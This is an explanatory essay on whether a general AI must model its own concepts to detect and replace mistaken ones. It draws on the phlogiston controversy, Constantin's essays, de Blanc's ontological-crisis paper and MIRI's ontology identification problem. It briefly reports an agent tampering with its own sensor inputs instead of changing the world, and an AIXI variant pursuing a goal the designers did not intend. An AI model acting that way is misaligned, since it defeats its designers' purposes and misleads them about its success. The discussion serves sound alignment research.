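# Must a general AI understand its own concepts to notice they are mistaken?

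## Concepts, ontologies and self-models: what the argument is about

Artificial general intelligence, or general AI, is an AI system that could do the whole range of intellectual work that people do, including work nobody had prepared it for. Researchers disagree about what such a system would need. In a 2023 essay, the writer Sarah Constantin argued that a capable agent will meet situations its concepts do not fit, so it must be able to discover that a concept it relies on is mistaken and replace it with a better one. According to this argument, the agent must in some sense understand its own concepts, and it is unclear how to build a machine that does.

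### Ontologies

An agent's ontology is the set of kinds, properties and relations it uses to describe the world. Its world-model is whatever it uses internally to predict what will happen, including the effects of its own actions. The two are easy to confuse. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, used "ontology" for the agent's whole model of its environment, and thought that an agent with a fixed ontology could not be very powerful. The narrower sense is more useful here, because an agent can improve its predictions a great deal while using the same kinds, properties and relations.

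*Taking Up Thagard's Challenge* (Bozdag and De Benedetto, 2022) gives a more exact picture, taken from the philosopher Paul Thagard. Concepts form a network with several sorts of link, including kind (a canary is a kind of bird), part (a beak is part of a bird), rule (canaries are yellow) and instance (Tweety is a canary). The kind and part links determine what the world consists of, while the others record facts about it. Thagard ranked changes to such a network by how radical they are. The mildest add an instance or a rule. More radical changes add parts, kinds or concepts, and still more radical ones merge two kinds or move a concept to another branch. The most radical change the principle that orders the whole tree, as when Darwin replaced a classification by form with one by descent.

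Ontology change means replacing or restructuring the kinds, rather than changing beliefs about them. People go through it too. An entry on the discussion forum LessWrong gives the example of a believer who loses faith in God and finds that many earlier goals no longer make sense.

### A wrong belief, a wrong law and a mistaken concept

One case from eighteenth-century chemistry contains three different errors. The German chemist Georg Ernst Stahl held that things burn because they contain phlogiston, an inflammable principle that escapes in burning. A metal heated in air turns to a powder, which chemists called a calx, and heating the calx with charcoal turns it back into metal. Stahl thought the metal lost phlogiston when it became a calx and regained it from the charcoal, which he took to be rich in phlogiston. His theory explained a good deal. Antoine Lavoisier's *Reflections on Phlogiston*,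 read to the Paris Academy in 1783, was meant to destroy the theory, but it credited Stahl with two lasting discoveries: that metals burn, and that the capacity to burn can pass from one body to another.

Suppose a chemist of Stahl's school believes that charcoal holds only a little phlogiston, and then sees a small piece restore a large quantity of lead. He raises his estimate, which corrects a wrong belief but leaves his concept of phlogiston unchanged.

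He may also be wrong about a law. Stahl took phlogiston to have weight, so a metal should become lighter as it turns to calx. In fact metals become heavier, iron by more than a third. Chemists on every side could measure weight, so a balance is enough to correct the law. In 1773 Lavoisier heated metals with a burning glass in known quantities of air, and found that the metal gained exactly the weight of the air that disappeared. The French chemist Pierre-Joseph Macquer accepted that metals take up air when they burn, but he kept phlogiston and supposed that it left the metal as the air went in.

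The remaining error is that phlogiston does not exist. In the sense that matters for the argument about AI, a concept is mistaken when it divides up the world in the wrong way, and so leads its user to predict or act badly whatever beliefs are stated with it. Better estimates of the phlogiston in charcoal do not fix this. Stahl thought a metal was a compound of calx and phlogiston, while Lavoisier thought the calx was a compound of metal and oxygen, so chemists had to do more than drop the word "phlogiston". They had to revise the relations among most of the substances they handled.

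Thagard thought the distinction between a mistaken concept and a wrong belief was very sharp. He claimed that formal theories of belief revision, which logicians use to model how a reasoner updates a set of statements, could capture only the two mildest changes on his scale. Bozdag and De Benedetto built a formal system that reproduces every change on the scale except the reordering of the whole tree, but it revises networks of concepts instead of sets of beliefs, so they concede much of Thagard's point. De Blanc separated an agent's uncertainty about which state the world is in from its uncertainty about which model of the world is correct, then suggested that a designer might remove this separation by putting everything into a single model. The distinction between concepts and beliefs may therefore depend partly on how one builds the agent.

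### Why more data may not expose a mistaken concept

In his 1783 paper *Conclusion of the Experiments and Observations concerning the Attractive Powers*, the Irish chemist Richard Kirwan reported how much of each mineral acid various substances take up, including alkalies, earths and phlogiston. He carefully measured something real, but he stated the result as a quantity of acid "taken up by phlogiston". A thousand more results in that form would have made the number more precise without raising the question of whether phlogiston exists.

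A second difficulty is that people can adjust a flexible concept to fit evidence against it. When chemists could no longer ignore the gain in weight, Antoine Baumé proposed that nearly pure fire replaces the phlogiston that leaves a metal, and that this fire has weight. Macquer redefined phlogiston as the matter of light. Lavoisier complained that Macquer had kept the word but abandoned the thing it named. Baumé's proposal was at least testable. Lavoisier burned phosphorus and found that the heat it released had no weight that his best instruments could detect.

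The old concept could also yield correct predictions. The historian and philosopher of science Hasok Chang describes one in *The Hidden History of Phlogiston*. In 1783, Joseph Priestley took inflammable air (hydrogen) to be phlogiston itself, and predicted that a calx heated in it would turn back into metal. He tried it with lead calx and a large burning lens, and it worked. Lavoisier answered that the hydrogen had combined with oxygen from the calx to make water. Priestley repeated the experiment over mercury, where any water would be visible, and found water. He then adopted Henry Cavendish's new version of the phlogiston theory.

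Cavendish's version shows how far two ontologies can agree about the data. He took oxygen to be water deprived of phlogiston, and hydrogen to be water with phlogiston added. Write φ for phlogiston, W for water and E for what remains of a metal without its phlogiston. The metal is then E + φ and oxygen is W − φ. When the metal burns, the two combine:

(E + φ) + (W − φ) = E + W

The phlogiston cancels in Cavendish's account, so he would describe the product as E plus water, while Lavoisier would describe it as metal plus oxygen. Both expect the air to disappear and the solid to gain the air's weight. Cavendish wrote in 1784 that it would be "very difficult to determine by experiment" which opinion was truer, and he stayed with phlogiston.

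Chang uses this history to argue against the familiar account in which the evidence refuted phlogiston and chemists switched at once. Lavoisier's theory also had failures. He held that every acid contains oxygen, which is false of hydrochloric acid, and he explained the heat of burning by a fluid, caloric, that was as unobservable as phlogiston. Many respected chemists still resisted his theory or sought a compromise after 1790. In 1796 Priestley was still asking Lavoisier's French allies to answer his objections, in *Considerations on the Doctrine of Phlogiston and the Decomposition of Water*. Chang's argument is good, and it makes the problem harder for an AI agent, because a mistaken concept may not produce many failed predictions that its rival avoids, and the rival may introduce another mistaken concept.

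Research on how students learn science supports this view. In *Three Types of Conceptual Change* (2008), the psychologist Michelene Chi separates false beliefs, flawed mental models and category mistakes. Her division is close to the one above, though by a mental model she means a whole system of beliefs, not a single law. False beliefs respond to correction. Twelve eighth-graders held 31 stable false beliefs about blood circulation, and they revised 71% of them when a text directly contradicted them. Flawed models can often be corrected too. Five of eight students who thought that blood runs in one loop arrived at the correct double loop after reading a passage and explaining it to themselves. Knowing many facts did not guarantee a correct model, since students with the one-loop model held from 5 to 35 correct beliefs.

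Category mistakes are harder to correct. Chi's example comes from a 1988 study by Law and Ogborne, in which students wrote computer programs that expressed their own ideas about motion. One student wrote a rule that gravity causes an object's motion if no other external force acts on it. She expected the program to name gravity as the cause of an apple's fall, but it didn't, because she had also listed weight among the external forces. She took gravity off the list and the program still failed, since air currents act on anything in air. Rewriting the rule again didn't fix it. She had immediate feedback and was willing to revise, but through all these changes she kept the assumption that every motion needs something to supply it with force. This is only one student, and Chi chose her to illustrate a theory.

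Statisticians call a learner misspecified when none of its hypotheses is true. More data can only lead it to the least bad of those hypotheses.

### Three grades of self-model

A self-model is a representation that an agent has of its own concepts, predictions or reasoning and can use to guide what it does. A log of past errors that the agent never consults is not a self-model. The definition does not require consciousness. People who say that an AI needs a self-model may mean very different things, so it helps to separate three grades.

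Grade 1 is error access, which means the agent can tell what it predicted and how far the outcome differed from that prediction. A programmer can supply this in a few lines of code that store each forecast and compare it with the result. The student with the falling apple had error access, and so did any chemist who expected a calx to weigh less than the original metal and found that it weighed more. With error access alone, an agent can tell that something has gone wrong, but not whether the fault lies in a belief, a law, a concept or the chemist's balance.

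Grade 2 is concept access, in which the agent represents a concept as its own and as possibly wrong. A chemist with concept access can think "this charcoal is full of phlogiston" and can also think "phlogiston is an idea I use, and it may not exist". Lavoisier was asking for this when he begged his readers to forget for a moment that Stahl's theory had ever existed. Chi holds that students need something similar to correct a category mistake, because they must first become aware that they have made one. They must also have the category to which the thing belongs. A student who learns that heat does not flow like a fluid, but has no notion of a pattern that arises from countless random collisions, cannot put heat in the right category. Chi knew of no research that had tested teaching of this kind, so her account of what people need is a proposal.

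Grade 3 is a concept theory, meaning the agent's own theory of how its mind forms concepts. It would let the agent explain how it came to believe in phlogiston and predict where else it is likely to go wrong. Chi offers part of such a theory for humans, which is that we sort things by how they look. This nearly always works in daily life, so we treat heat entering a cool room like water running down a stream. A student who knew this about herself could distrust her idea of electricity before any experiment contradicted it. Lavoisier explained Stahl's error in much the same way, remarking that chemists of Stahl's day knew only the parts of burning that strike the senses. But he did not apply this explanation to himself, and he put a fluid of heat at the centre of his own chemistry.

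### Trained weights and working text

A language model is a neural network trained to predict the next piece of a text. Training adjusts a very large number of numerical parameters, called weights, which developers usually freeze afterward. In use, the model works on a text that may include a user's request, documents and the model's own output so far, up to a length limit called the context window. Its concepts can therefore be in the weights or in this text.

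*When Thoughts Become Memory* (2026) describes two ways for a frozen model to absorb new data. In the first, the model computes a temporary memory from the data and uses it to make predictions, while its weights stay unchanged. The second is fine-tuning, which trains the model further to write the data into its weights.

If a language model were trained only on chemistry books from before 1770, and a user gave it Lavoisier's papers and asked why iron gains weight when heated, it might answer in terms of oxygen. If the user then asked again in a new conversation without the papers, it would answer in terms of phlogiston. Reading the papers would not have changed the model's weights, because answering a question uses the weights to compute an output and some temporary values without changing the weights themselves. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) therefore counts the use of examples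 in a prompt as learning but not as training. The user could save the papers and supply them every time, but the oxygen concept would last only as long as somebody kept doing so.

A change in the working text can still have a powerful effect while it lasts. *Learning without training* (Dherin, Munn and colleagues, 2025) showed mathematically that running a standard transformer block, the basic unit of most language models, with a context is equivalent to running it without the context but with slightly different weights. These different weights are only a way of describing the calculation, so the stored weights stay the same and the effect ends when the context is removed.

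It is less clear what the working text contributes. According to *Agentic Large Language Models*, a few examples are enough because they call up knowledge the model already stored in training. Dherin and colleagues stress that models can pick up patterns from a prompt that were absent from their training, and add that how they do this is still largely unknown. A model that starts using a better concept partway through a conversation may therefore have formed it there or already learned it in training.

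### The question and three answers to it

The argument is about whether a general AI needs a self-model, and of which grade, to notice that one of its concepts is mistaken and replace it. It is also about whether anyone can build such an agent with current methods. One view is that people first need a theory of how the agent could change its ontology and still pursue the goals it had stated in the old one. Another is that a learning method is missing, because present systems reuse concepts that people have made and do not create their own. A third is that scaled machine learning, meaning training large neural networks with more data, computing power and trial-and-error learning, could produce the ability without anyone designing it by hand.

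## The argument as stated in 2023, and how its author revised it

Sarah Constantin published her essay "Why I Am Not An AI Doomer" in April 2023. "Doomer" is slang for someone who expects advanced AI to kill everyone. Constantin granted that such an AI would be hard to control, which one reader was sorry to see, but she was calm because she thought it was far off. *[Link] Sarah Constantin*, the post that introduced the essay to LessWrong readers, gives her estimate for agentic general AI, meaning AI that pursues goals of its own accord, as more than ten years away.

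### What the essay asked of an agent

Constantin thought an agent needs a world-model, causal reasoning, and goals that survive a change of ontology. She doubted that language models or the other main lines of research would supply these, and concluded that nobody knew how to build machines that pursue goals "coherently and persistently".

She argues that acting for a purpose requires causal reasoning, because an agent that chooses an action for its consequences has to consider what would happen if it acted differently, and it cannot work that out from correlations alone. One reader gave the example of a cat batting at a moving toy. The cat usually misses, but when he hits the toy, it usually makes a noise. Hits are therefore more closely correlated with the noise than with the batting, even though the batting, not the noise, causes them. Other readers were less sure that people are naturally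 good at causal reasoning. One mentioned a baseball player who wore odd socks once, played well, and kept wearing them.

Constantin had expected little money to go into robots, which could learn causes by acting on the world. A commenter replied that video games provide the same kind of experience cheaply, since a player acts and then sees the result. This is a good reply about causal reasoning, but it is a weaker one about mistaken concepts. A causal model relates variables that come from the agent's ontology. By intervening, an agent can learn which of these variables affect which others without questioning the variables themselves. Priestley intervened on the world when he heated lead calx in hydrogen, and the result was what his phlogiston theory predicted.

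Some people who shared Constantin's conclusion later dropped part of her case. The Deep Dish, a blog that drew on her essay in 2025, granted that language models had learned causality and world-models because predicting text well requires them. It said the remaining gap was in agency and the ability to create new explanations.

The same blog quotes Constantin on a kind of thinking that she considered different from trial and error. Someone repairing a device tries the standard tricks without success, then stops, looks at the device differently, and sees that one part sits behind another, so the front has to come off first. This is close to the ability in question, because the repairer replaces one description of the device with a better one. But the example is evidence about how the change feels to a person, and a change that feels sudden could still come from a lot of unconscious trial and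 error.

### The chess engine

Constantin illustrated the problem with a chess engine. A programmer can encode a position as a grid of numbers, a line of letters or a photograph of the board. Constantin claimed that an engine trained on only one of these formats generally could not transfer its knowledge to another. An engine trained on the grid learns to link particular numbers in particular places to good moves. If someone then gives it a photograph, the numbers represent brightness, and nothing in the engine connects a patch of dark pixels with the code it learned for a black rook. A person who learned the game on a wooden board, by contrast, can follow a printed diagram after a short explanation.

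One reader answered that it is easy to connect the engine to a vision network and have it play from pictures. Another pointed out that this takes two AI systems, plus code that turns the output of one into input for the other, and the engine still cannot read a picture. A third reader objected that specialised models are like regions of a brain, and that what matters is whether the whole system is intelligent, since a single neuron doesn't pursue goals in the world either.

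Judging the whole system is fair, but a programmer wrote the connecting code already knowing that the picture and the grid describe the same game. If the format changes, somebody has to notice that the old code no longer fits and write new code. The combined system can play from pictures but can do neither of these things, so the objection moves Constantin's problem from the engine to the programmer.

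The reader who proposed the vision network had a better example in language models, which can translate between two languages without anyone writing a connector for that pair, even when their training data contains no direct translations between them. Such a model must have learned something the two languages share, which suggests that Constantin's claim holds for narrow engines but not for every system that learns. However, the model was trained on both languages, so the example doesn't show what happens with a format absent from its training data.

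A further difficulty with the chess example is that changing the format leaves the ontology unchanged. The grid and the photograph contain the same rooks, squares and checks, and every position in one has an exact counterpart in the other. Ontology change is harder because the old and new concepts may have no exact counterparts. In atomic chess, a variant of the game, a capture sets off an explosion that removes the captured piece, the capturing piece and most of the pieces next to them. A piece in ordinary chess is defended if its side could recapture after losing it, but in atomic chess the capturing piece is gone, so there is nothing to recapture. An engine that sorted pieces into defended and undefended would judge captures badly however accurately it read the board, and it would need a new concept, such as which pieces stand within range of a blast. Constantin's example shows that knowledge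 can depend on a format, but not how an agent could find out that "defended" had stopped being a useful way to sort pieces.

### The argument in numbered premises

A commenter restated the part of the essay about ontology change: an AI must model itself well enough to understand when its concepts are mistaken; building such an AI takes many insights about agents that people do not have; therefore people cannot build one. With the unstated steps filled in, the argument is as follows.

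1. A general AI will meet situations that its concepts do not fit.
2. To go on acting well in such situations, it must notice that a concept is mistaken and replace it.
3. To notice this, it must understand and model itself.
4. Building an AI that models itself well enough requires new insights into how agents work.
5. Nobody has these insights.
6. Therefore nobody can build a general AI.

Premise 1 is mostly empirical. General AI by definition does work that nobody prepared it for, but familiar concepts do not always fail in unfamiliar work, and we can learn how often they do only from experience. Premise 2 is partly conceptual. If a concept leads an agent to act badly whatever beliefs go with it, the agent will act badly for as long as it keeps the concept. But the premise also assumes that the AI itself must replace the concept. Developers might instead find the fault and train a new version,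 and whether they could do so fast enough is an empirical question.

Whether premise 3 is true depends on the grade of self-model it requires, even though it looks like a conceptual claim. If error access is enough, premise 3 is easy to accept but premise 5 is false, because programmers can already build a system that records its failed predictions. If the AI needs a concept theory, an account of how its own mind forms concepts, premise 5 is plausible but premise 3 is doubtful, because Lavoisier replaced phlogiston without applying any such theory to himself. The argument works only if a single grade makes both premises true. The best candidate is concept access, the ability to doubt one's own concept, but it is far from obvious that nobody can build an agent with it.

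Premises 4 and 5 are empirical claims about engineering and about the state of knowledge in 2023. Between them and the conclusion, the argument moves from "we lack the theory" to "we cannot build it." If premise 4 means that nobody could design such an AI on purpose without the insights, it is quite believable, but it only follows that nobody can design one on purpose. To reach the stated conclusion, premise 4 has to mean that no method would produce such an AI without the insights. That rules out machine learning from the start, although machine learning produces abilities that the developers did not design and often cannot explain. Natural selection worked without any theory, and it produced human beings, who do replace mistaken concepts.

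Another reader's objection to the essay widens the gap. He accepted that a general AI needs a world-model but doubted that anyone could tell from a network's weights whether it had one. If he was right, developers might build an AI with the ability and not recognise it. He also claimed that an AI would begin to behave as an agent as soon as a prompt required it to. A second commenter objected that the AI may simply fail at a task that requires agency. This corrects the mistake of assuming that an AI will gain an ability because a task needs it. The argument's premises make the opposite mistake of assuming that an ability cannot arise without a theory of it.

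The conclusion is also stronger than what Constantin wrote. She held that people do not know how to build such machines, but she called an advance "of course not impossible". The commenter was unsure whether machine learning would find such programs, and thought that growing investment would bring good researchers to the question anyway.

The restatement also changes the subject. Constantin required goals to remain robust when the ontology changes, while the commenter required the AI to notice, through self-understanding, that its concepts are mistaken. An agent can do either without the other, so solving one problem could leave the other unsolved. If engineers replace an AI's world-model and carefully translate its goal into the new terms, the AI keeps its goal without noticing anything. Conversely, a believer who loses faith has noticed that a central concept was mistaken, but may no longer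 know what to aim at.

### Judging a new ontology by the old one

Constantin had connected concepts, goals and self-change eight years earlier. In a blog post of July 2015, *What's a good ontology?*, Constantin described an agent whose ontology is a network of concepts, each with a value attached. A situation makes some of the concepts active, through perception, inference or association. Standing a few yards from a lion activates "tan", "lion" and "danger". Write V(c) for the value of a concept c and f(c) for how active it is. The agent then evaluates the situation by multiplying and adding:

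value of the situation = V(c₁)f(c₁) + V(c₂)f(c₂) + V(c₃)f(c₃) + …

If "tan" has value 0, "lion" −1 and "danger" −10, and all three are fully active, the situation is worth −11. The agent compares the situations its possible actions would lead to and takes the action with the highest expected value.

One of these possible actions is to change the ontology by adding or removing a concept. The agent uses its present ontology to predict how it would act after the change and what would result, then scores the outcome with its present values. Suppose it considers removing "danger". Without that concept, it would value the lion at only −1, so it predicts that it would wander closer to lions and get hurt. It scores that outcome as very bad by its present values, so it keeps the concept.

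Constantin observed that changing an ontology generally changes values too. People can't give priority to civil rights unless they think civil rights exist, or want to explore other planets before learning that there are any. She worried that someone who took a pill that removed all concern for other people might be glad afterwards to have lost that concern, and that a computer program that modified itself for efficiency might end up with goals that would horrify its makers. Her safeguard was to judge each change by present values and accept only changes compatible with them. She would refuse the pill, for example, because she does not now want to become a sociopath.

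The safeguard is circular, because an agent whose ontology contains a mistaken concept uses that concept to decide whether to drop it. For example, a chemist of Stahl's school who wants to turn calx back into metal might consider giving up the concept of phlogiston. He believes charcoal works because it is rich in phlogiston, so he predicts that without the concept he would have no reason to choose charcoal, would try useless substances, and would get less metal. He therefore keeps the concept. His prediction is wrong, because a chemist who thinks in terms of oxygen also chooses charcoal, knowing that it takes the oxygen out of the calx.

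A similar problem affects values. An agent that scores an outcome with its present values gives no weight to anything it could want only after the change. Before people had the concept of other planets, for example, they would have placed no value on the chance to explore them. The method therefore tends to undervalue new concepts and to favor keeping old ones that are tied to something the agent values. It blocks the sociopath pill, but it might also have stopped a devout believer from considering whether God exists.

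Constantin's post offers a partial way out of this circle. She noted that people also judge models by accuracy, meaning how often their predictions come true, and by simplicity, meaning how few adjustable parts they have. An agent can measure accuracy from past predictions instead of forecasting it, and it can record those predictions in terms that both ontologies share, such as the balance readings that chemists on both sides could take. This breaks the circle for predictions if the ontologies share enough vocabulary to express something they disagree about. Sometimes they hardly disagree about anything they can both express, as the agreement between Cavendish and Lavoisier shows. Measuring accuracy also doesn't help the agent revise its goals. If the new ontology has no concept of phlogiston, the value once attached to phlogiston has nothing to multiply, and the agent can't determine by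 measurement whether to drop that value or attach it to something else.

She also argued that an ontology is good only relative to a purpose. Looking for tight, well-separated clusters of similar things is not enough to find natural concepts, because the clusters depend on how one measures similarity, and researchers can agree on a measure only after they agree on a task. People who live with bright synthetic dyes, for example, have more use for many colour words than their ancestors had. How well a concept serves a given goal is an objective question, but the goal itself depends on the ontology. Constantin concluded that choosing an ontology is iterative, with each version building on the one before, perhaps starting from a few simple perceptual concepts that babies are born with.

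Iteration reduces the circularity, since an agent can start with poor concepts and improve them. It works best when each step is an improvement by the standards of the one before. The change from phlogiston to oxygen did not obviously meet this condition. Dropping phlogiston alone would have left chemists with a worse theory, in which metals were compounds with only one ingredient. Constantin regarded robustness under changes of ontology as an open research problem and cited de Blanc's paper, discussed in the next section, as a preliminary attempt at it.

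The 2015 post also describes a self-model, although Constantin did not use the word there. An agent that treats "remove this concept" as a possible action must represent the concept as something it has and could do without, which is concept access. It must also predict how it would behave without the concept, which requires some knowledge of how its concepts guide its actions. The commenter's emphasis on self-understanding fits this earlier account well. But Constantin built that requirement into her imagined agent and did not show that every agent capable of replacing a concept must work this way.

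### What Constantin withdrew, and what she kept

Thirteen months after the essay appeared, Constantin no longer stood by it as written. In *Rethinking AI*, published on 24 May 2024, she explained that her argument had rested mostly on doubt that machine-learning models were on track to acquire whatever makes human intelligence special, or even what lets an animal's mind keep it alive. She had since lost that doubt, and now thought the industry would probably create minds "fully intelligent in every sense that we are" sooner or later.

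Her reasons were mainly about money and people. She had assumed that robots trained by AI made no business sense, because training them in the real world is expensive and ordinary industrial robots are cheaper. Then the robot company Figure AI raised $675 million, and Skild, which was building a general robot model, reportedly raised close to $300 million. She had also assumed that working outside the prevailing approach would ruin a researcher's career. In the 2023 essay she had expected any real advance to come from "rare maverick dreamer types" working for years without reward, and had suggested that it might be quite easy to persuade a handful of them not to seek too much public attention for their theories. By 2024 she saw that such people could get funding and respect. For example, Richard Sutton, who wrote the standard textbook on reinforcement learning, had co-founded a company to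 build general AI.

These examples reflected a broader change in Constantin's view of markets. She had thought that people are often lazy and cliquish, so valuable things go undone, as happened with nuclear power. She still thought this was true of individuals, but she had overlooked selection. When the group that builds the most powerful technology stands to gain a very large reward, the groups that work effectively win, and difficulty, expense or strangeness won't hold the others back for ever. She now believed that anyone with a halfway credible plan for a better kind of AI would get an adequate chance to test it.

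Constantin's revision does not contradict the claim that an agent must notice its mistaken concepts, or that building such an agent takes new insights. She gave up the assumption that those insights would arrive slowly because few people would look for them. The numbered argument leaves this assumption out, but a forecast of more than ten years requires it. Her revision is compatible with the view that a theory is missing, as long as someone finds it. She did not point to a model that had replaced a failing concept, and investment is weaker evidence than a working system would be, because it shows that people are trying but not that they will succeed. Markets select for what customers can see, and customers might not see whether a machine can revise its concepts until it meets a situation where those concepts fail.

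She kept two of her doubts. First, she still thought that an AI would have to interact with the physical world to master it. She did not believe that papers and manuals contain enough information for an AI to invent things that work at the first attempt, and she expected every new drug to go through laboratory experiments before animal tests. This matters for concepts too, because an agent that only reads will learn about the world through the categories used by the people who wrote the texts.

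The other was about agency. Constantin still thought there was something special about seeking goals, which humans and other mammals clearly do, though she admitted she did not fully understand it. She thought it might include awareness of one's own existence, and that an AI would need it before it could robustly protect itself or gather resources. As of May 2024, she did not think any model had it. Awareness of one's own existence is a different requirement from concept access, and an agent could have either without the other. For example, a program could flag one of its own categories as unreliable without being aware that it exists.

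A year later, Constantin (2025) returned to the self when she began a series on consciousness in her newsletter, *Rough Diamonds*. The series drew on neuroscience and included a post on the sense of an "I". Summing it up in *Making Sense of Consciousness Part 8*, she separated three things that people mean by consciousness: noticing things, being awake, and having a sense of self. She took noticing to be primary and the other two to be derivative. If she is right, a creature could notice a great deal before it had any sense of self, although it takes more to notice that phlogiston is a mistake than to notice that a calx has gained weight.

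## The view that a theory is missing: keeping goals when the ontology changes

Constantin's 2015 post left open what should happen to the value an agent attached to a concept if its new ontology lacks that concept. Peter de Blanc had proposed a procedure four years earlier, while at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, the nonprofit now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). His paper is useful for judging the view that a theory is missing, because it shows how much one has to assume to carry even a simple goal over to a new ontology.

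De Blanc described an agent that has learned classical physics and must keep a region of space at a certain temperature. Temperature in that model depends on the movement of atoms, so a programmer can write the goal in terms of atoms. If the agent then adopts quantum mechanics, its new model may not contain atoms as basic objects, in which case it can no longer compute whether it is reaching its goal. A programmer could avoid this by defining the goal in terms of the agent's sensory inputs, which stay the same when the model changes. De Blanc found this unsatisfactory because people build agents to change the world, and an agent whose goal concerns only its inputs may tamper with them instead.

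### A map from new states to old ones

The procedure works on small models with a finite number of hidden states. At each step the agent acts, the model moves to a new state with probabilities that depend on the action and the previous state, and the agent receives a sensor reading that depends on the new state. The old and new models have the same actions and readings but different states.

Write U for the old utility function, which gives a number to each old state. The procedure looks for a map φ that turns each new state x into a set of probabilities over old states. The new utility of x is then an average over the old states s:

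U′(x) = U(φ(x)) = Σ φ(s | x) U(s)

The hard part is choosing φ. De Blanc wanted the choice to depend only on the structure of the two models, not on the names of their states. He also wanted two nearly identical models to produce a map that nearly matches them state for state. So he looked for a second map, from old states back to new ones, and tested the two together. If we translate a new state into old states, use the old model to predict what an action will do, and translate the result back, the answer should be close to what the new model predicts directly. The same test applies in the other direction, and a state and its translation should also lead to similar sensor readings.

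He measured each mismatch by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares a true distribution P with an approximation Q:

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(i) log [P(i) / Q(i)]

This is zero when the two are equal, and it grows as Q gives less probability to what happens. The procedure adds up the mismatches and picks the pair of maps with the smallest total.

De Blanc tried this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four cells. The agent can move left or right and can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. Then it discovers that the corridor has five cells. A simple search program started from random maps between the new cells and the old ones, improved them in small steps, and reached different answers on different runs. The best of ten runs matched each end with the same end of the old corridor, the second cell with the old second,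 and the fourth with the old third. It matched the middle cell to the old second cell with probability 0.503 and to the old third with probability 0.496. Since only the right end had any utility in the old model, it is still the only cell with any, as most people would expect.

De Blanc remarked that one can translate from one model to the other and back while losing little, which is true at the ends of the corridor but not in the middle. By his own figures, the middle cell maps back to itself with a probability of only 0.276. The map also predicts badly there. An agent that moves right from the middle cell always arrives in the fourth cell, but the translated prediction gives that cell a probability of about 0.36 and gives the right end, which the agent cannot reach in one step, about 0.5. Even in a corridor of five cells, the best map he found was a compromise. He called the method ad hoc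 and too slow for large models, and he did not apply it to the change from classical to quantum physics.

### A state the old goal never settled

The split in the middle cell did no harm because both of the old cells were worth 0. A smaller example shows what happens when they differ. Suppose a robot's old model of a lamp has two states, A (off) and B (on), with U(A) = 0 and U(B) = 1. A better model has three: x (dark), y (dim) and z (bright). The map sends x to A and z to B, and it sends y to each with probability one half. The new utilities are:

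U′(x) = 0

U′(y) = ½ × 0 + ½ × 1 = 0.5

U′(z) = 1

The lamp's owner never thought about dim light. It may be as useless to her as darkness if she wanted to read, or as good as full brightness if she wanted to avoid falling on the stairs. Both wishes give the same U on the old states, so the old goal doesn't distinguish them, and the formula returns 0.5 in either case. The robot will then be indifferent between dim light for certain and a coin toss between darkness and full light, even though nobody gave it that preference.

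The one half came from comparing how the two models respond to actions, and it measures how closely y behaves like each of the old states. The formula treats it as the probability that the lamp is on, but the lamp is known to be dim.

The corridor example has the same ambiguity. If the goal had been to stand in the third of the four cells, the new utilities would have been 1 for the fourth cell and 0.496 for the middle one. Those utilities are right if the programmer meant "one step from the right end" but wrong if the programmer meant "two steps from the left end".

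One critic thought an agent would rarely have to search for the map, because the evidence for a new ontology usually suggests how it relates to the old one. Special relativity, for example, set a limit on speeds and also explained how to add them. This makes the search easier, but an agent could know how dim light relates to the old states and still not know whether the owner would be content with it.

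The same critic worried about cases where the new ontology is more detailed than the old one. Suppose an agent values position 0 at 0, position 1 at 1 and so on up to 9, then discovers that each position is really ten smaller ones. If the map sends each group of ten to one old position, the agent gains nothing by moving from 41 to 49 and then a whole point by moving to 50. A defender of the method replied that φ is probabilistic and could change gradually from one position to the next. The critic suggested choosing the smoothest or simplest utility function that has the right average over each group. Smoothness is a sensible assumption for a corridor but perhaps not for a lamp on a staircase, so the designer would have to supply preferences about how to extend the old goal, because the goal itself doesn't contain them.

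### An agent that never abandons its ontology

A more basic objection is that a well-designed agent would never face this problem. De Blanc's agent has two ontologies and moves its goal between them. Designers could instead define both the goal and the agent's prior (the probabilities it gives to hypotheses before seeing any data) in a single ontology that can express any computable process. When something surprises this agent, it builds a more complicated hypothesis in the same terms. It never abandons its ontology, so its goal always applies.

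A thought experiment in the LessWrong entry *ontology identification* tests this reply. It starts from AIXI, an idealised agent defined by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. AIXI has unlimited computing power and considers every computable hypothesis about its environment, favouring simpler ones as the universal prior does. The variant in the thought experiment, AIXI-atomic, considers only hypotheses in which the universe is made of classical atoms. Its goal is to make as much diamond as possible, and it counts as diamond any carbon atoms that are each bonded to four other carbon atoms.

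If AIXI-atomic observes experiments in quantum physics, its simplest explanation will be a universe containing an enormous computer, built from classical atoms, that simulates quantum physics and controls what the agent's camera shows. This hypothesis predicts the experiments correctly, though it sounds absurd, and the agent's goal still has a definite meaning. But the goal now refers to diamonds in the imagined universe outside the computer. It excludes real diamonds, because they contain no basic carbon atoms.

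So the critic who offered this reply is right that the goal stays well defined. That doesn't help the designers, because the goal is no longer about the thing they had in mind, and the critic conceded that this could happen. The example also complicates the claim that an agent must notice its mistaken concepts. AIXI-atomic always keeps the concept of a basic carbon atom, and its predictions are never worse for it. Baumé protected phlogiston in a similar way when he gave fire a weight. AIXI-atomic acts well by its own standards, and its concept is mistaken only for people who wanted ordinary diamonds.

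Unlimited computing power matters a great deal here. A real machine would not have enough computing power to predict a laboratory experiment by simulating a computer that simulates the laboratory, so it would have a strong practical reason to adopt quantum concepts directly. It would then face de Blanc's problem after all.

### Finding diamonds in a world-model

MIRI made the problem part of its research programme, and Soares and Fallenstein (2014) named it ontology identification in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*. The problem is to find what a goal stated in one ontology refers to inside a given world-model, and to determine which kinds of model make this possible. They too used diamond as the example, because it can be defined precisely in terms of atoms. The world-model, however, may be any program that predicts what the agent observes. People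 know what the program's outputs mean because they have to match the signal from the agent's camera, but there is no general rule for identifying which part of its workings, if any, represents a carbon atom.

*Ontology identification* describes an extreme case in which a program predicts a camera's signal well by simulating a universe where an advanced civilisation has been persuaded to forecast it. To count diamonds, one would then have to find the civilisation, read its members' minds and locate their concept of diamond. The entry therefore suggests restricting the agent to hypotheses in a more transparent language, such as networks of causes and effects. A goal could then refer to whatever causes pictures of diamonds. This may still fail if the best hypothesis in that language is a network that simulates some other program.

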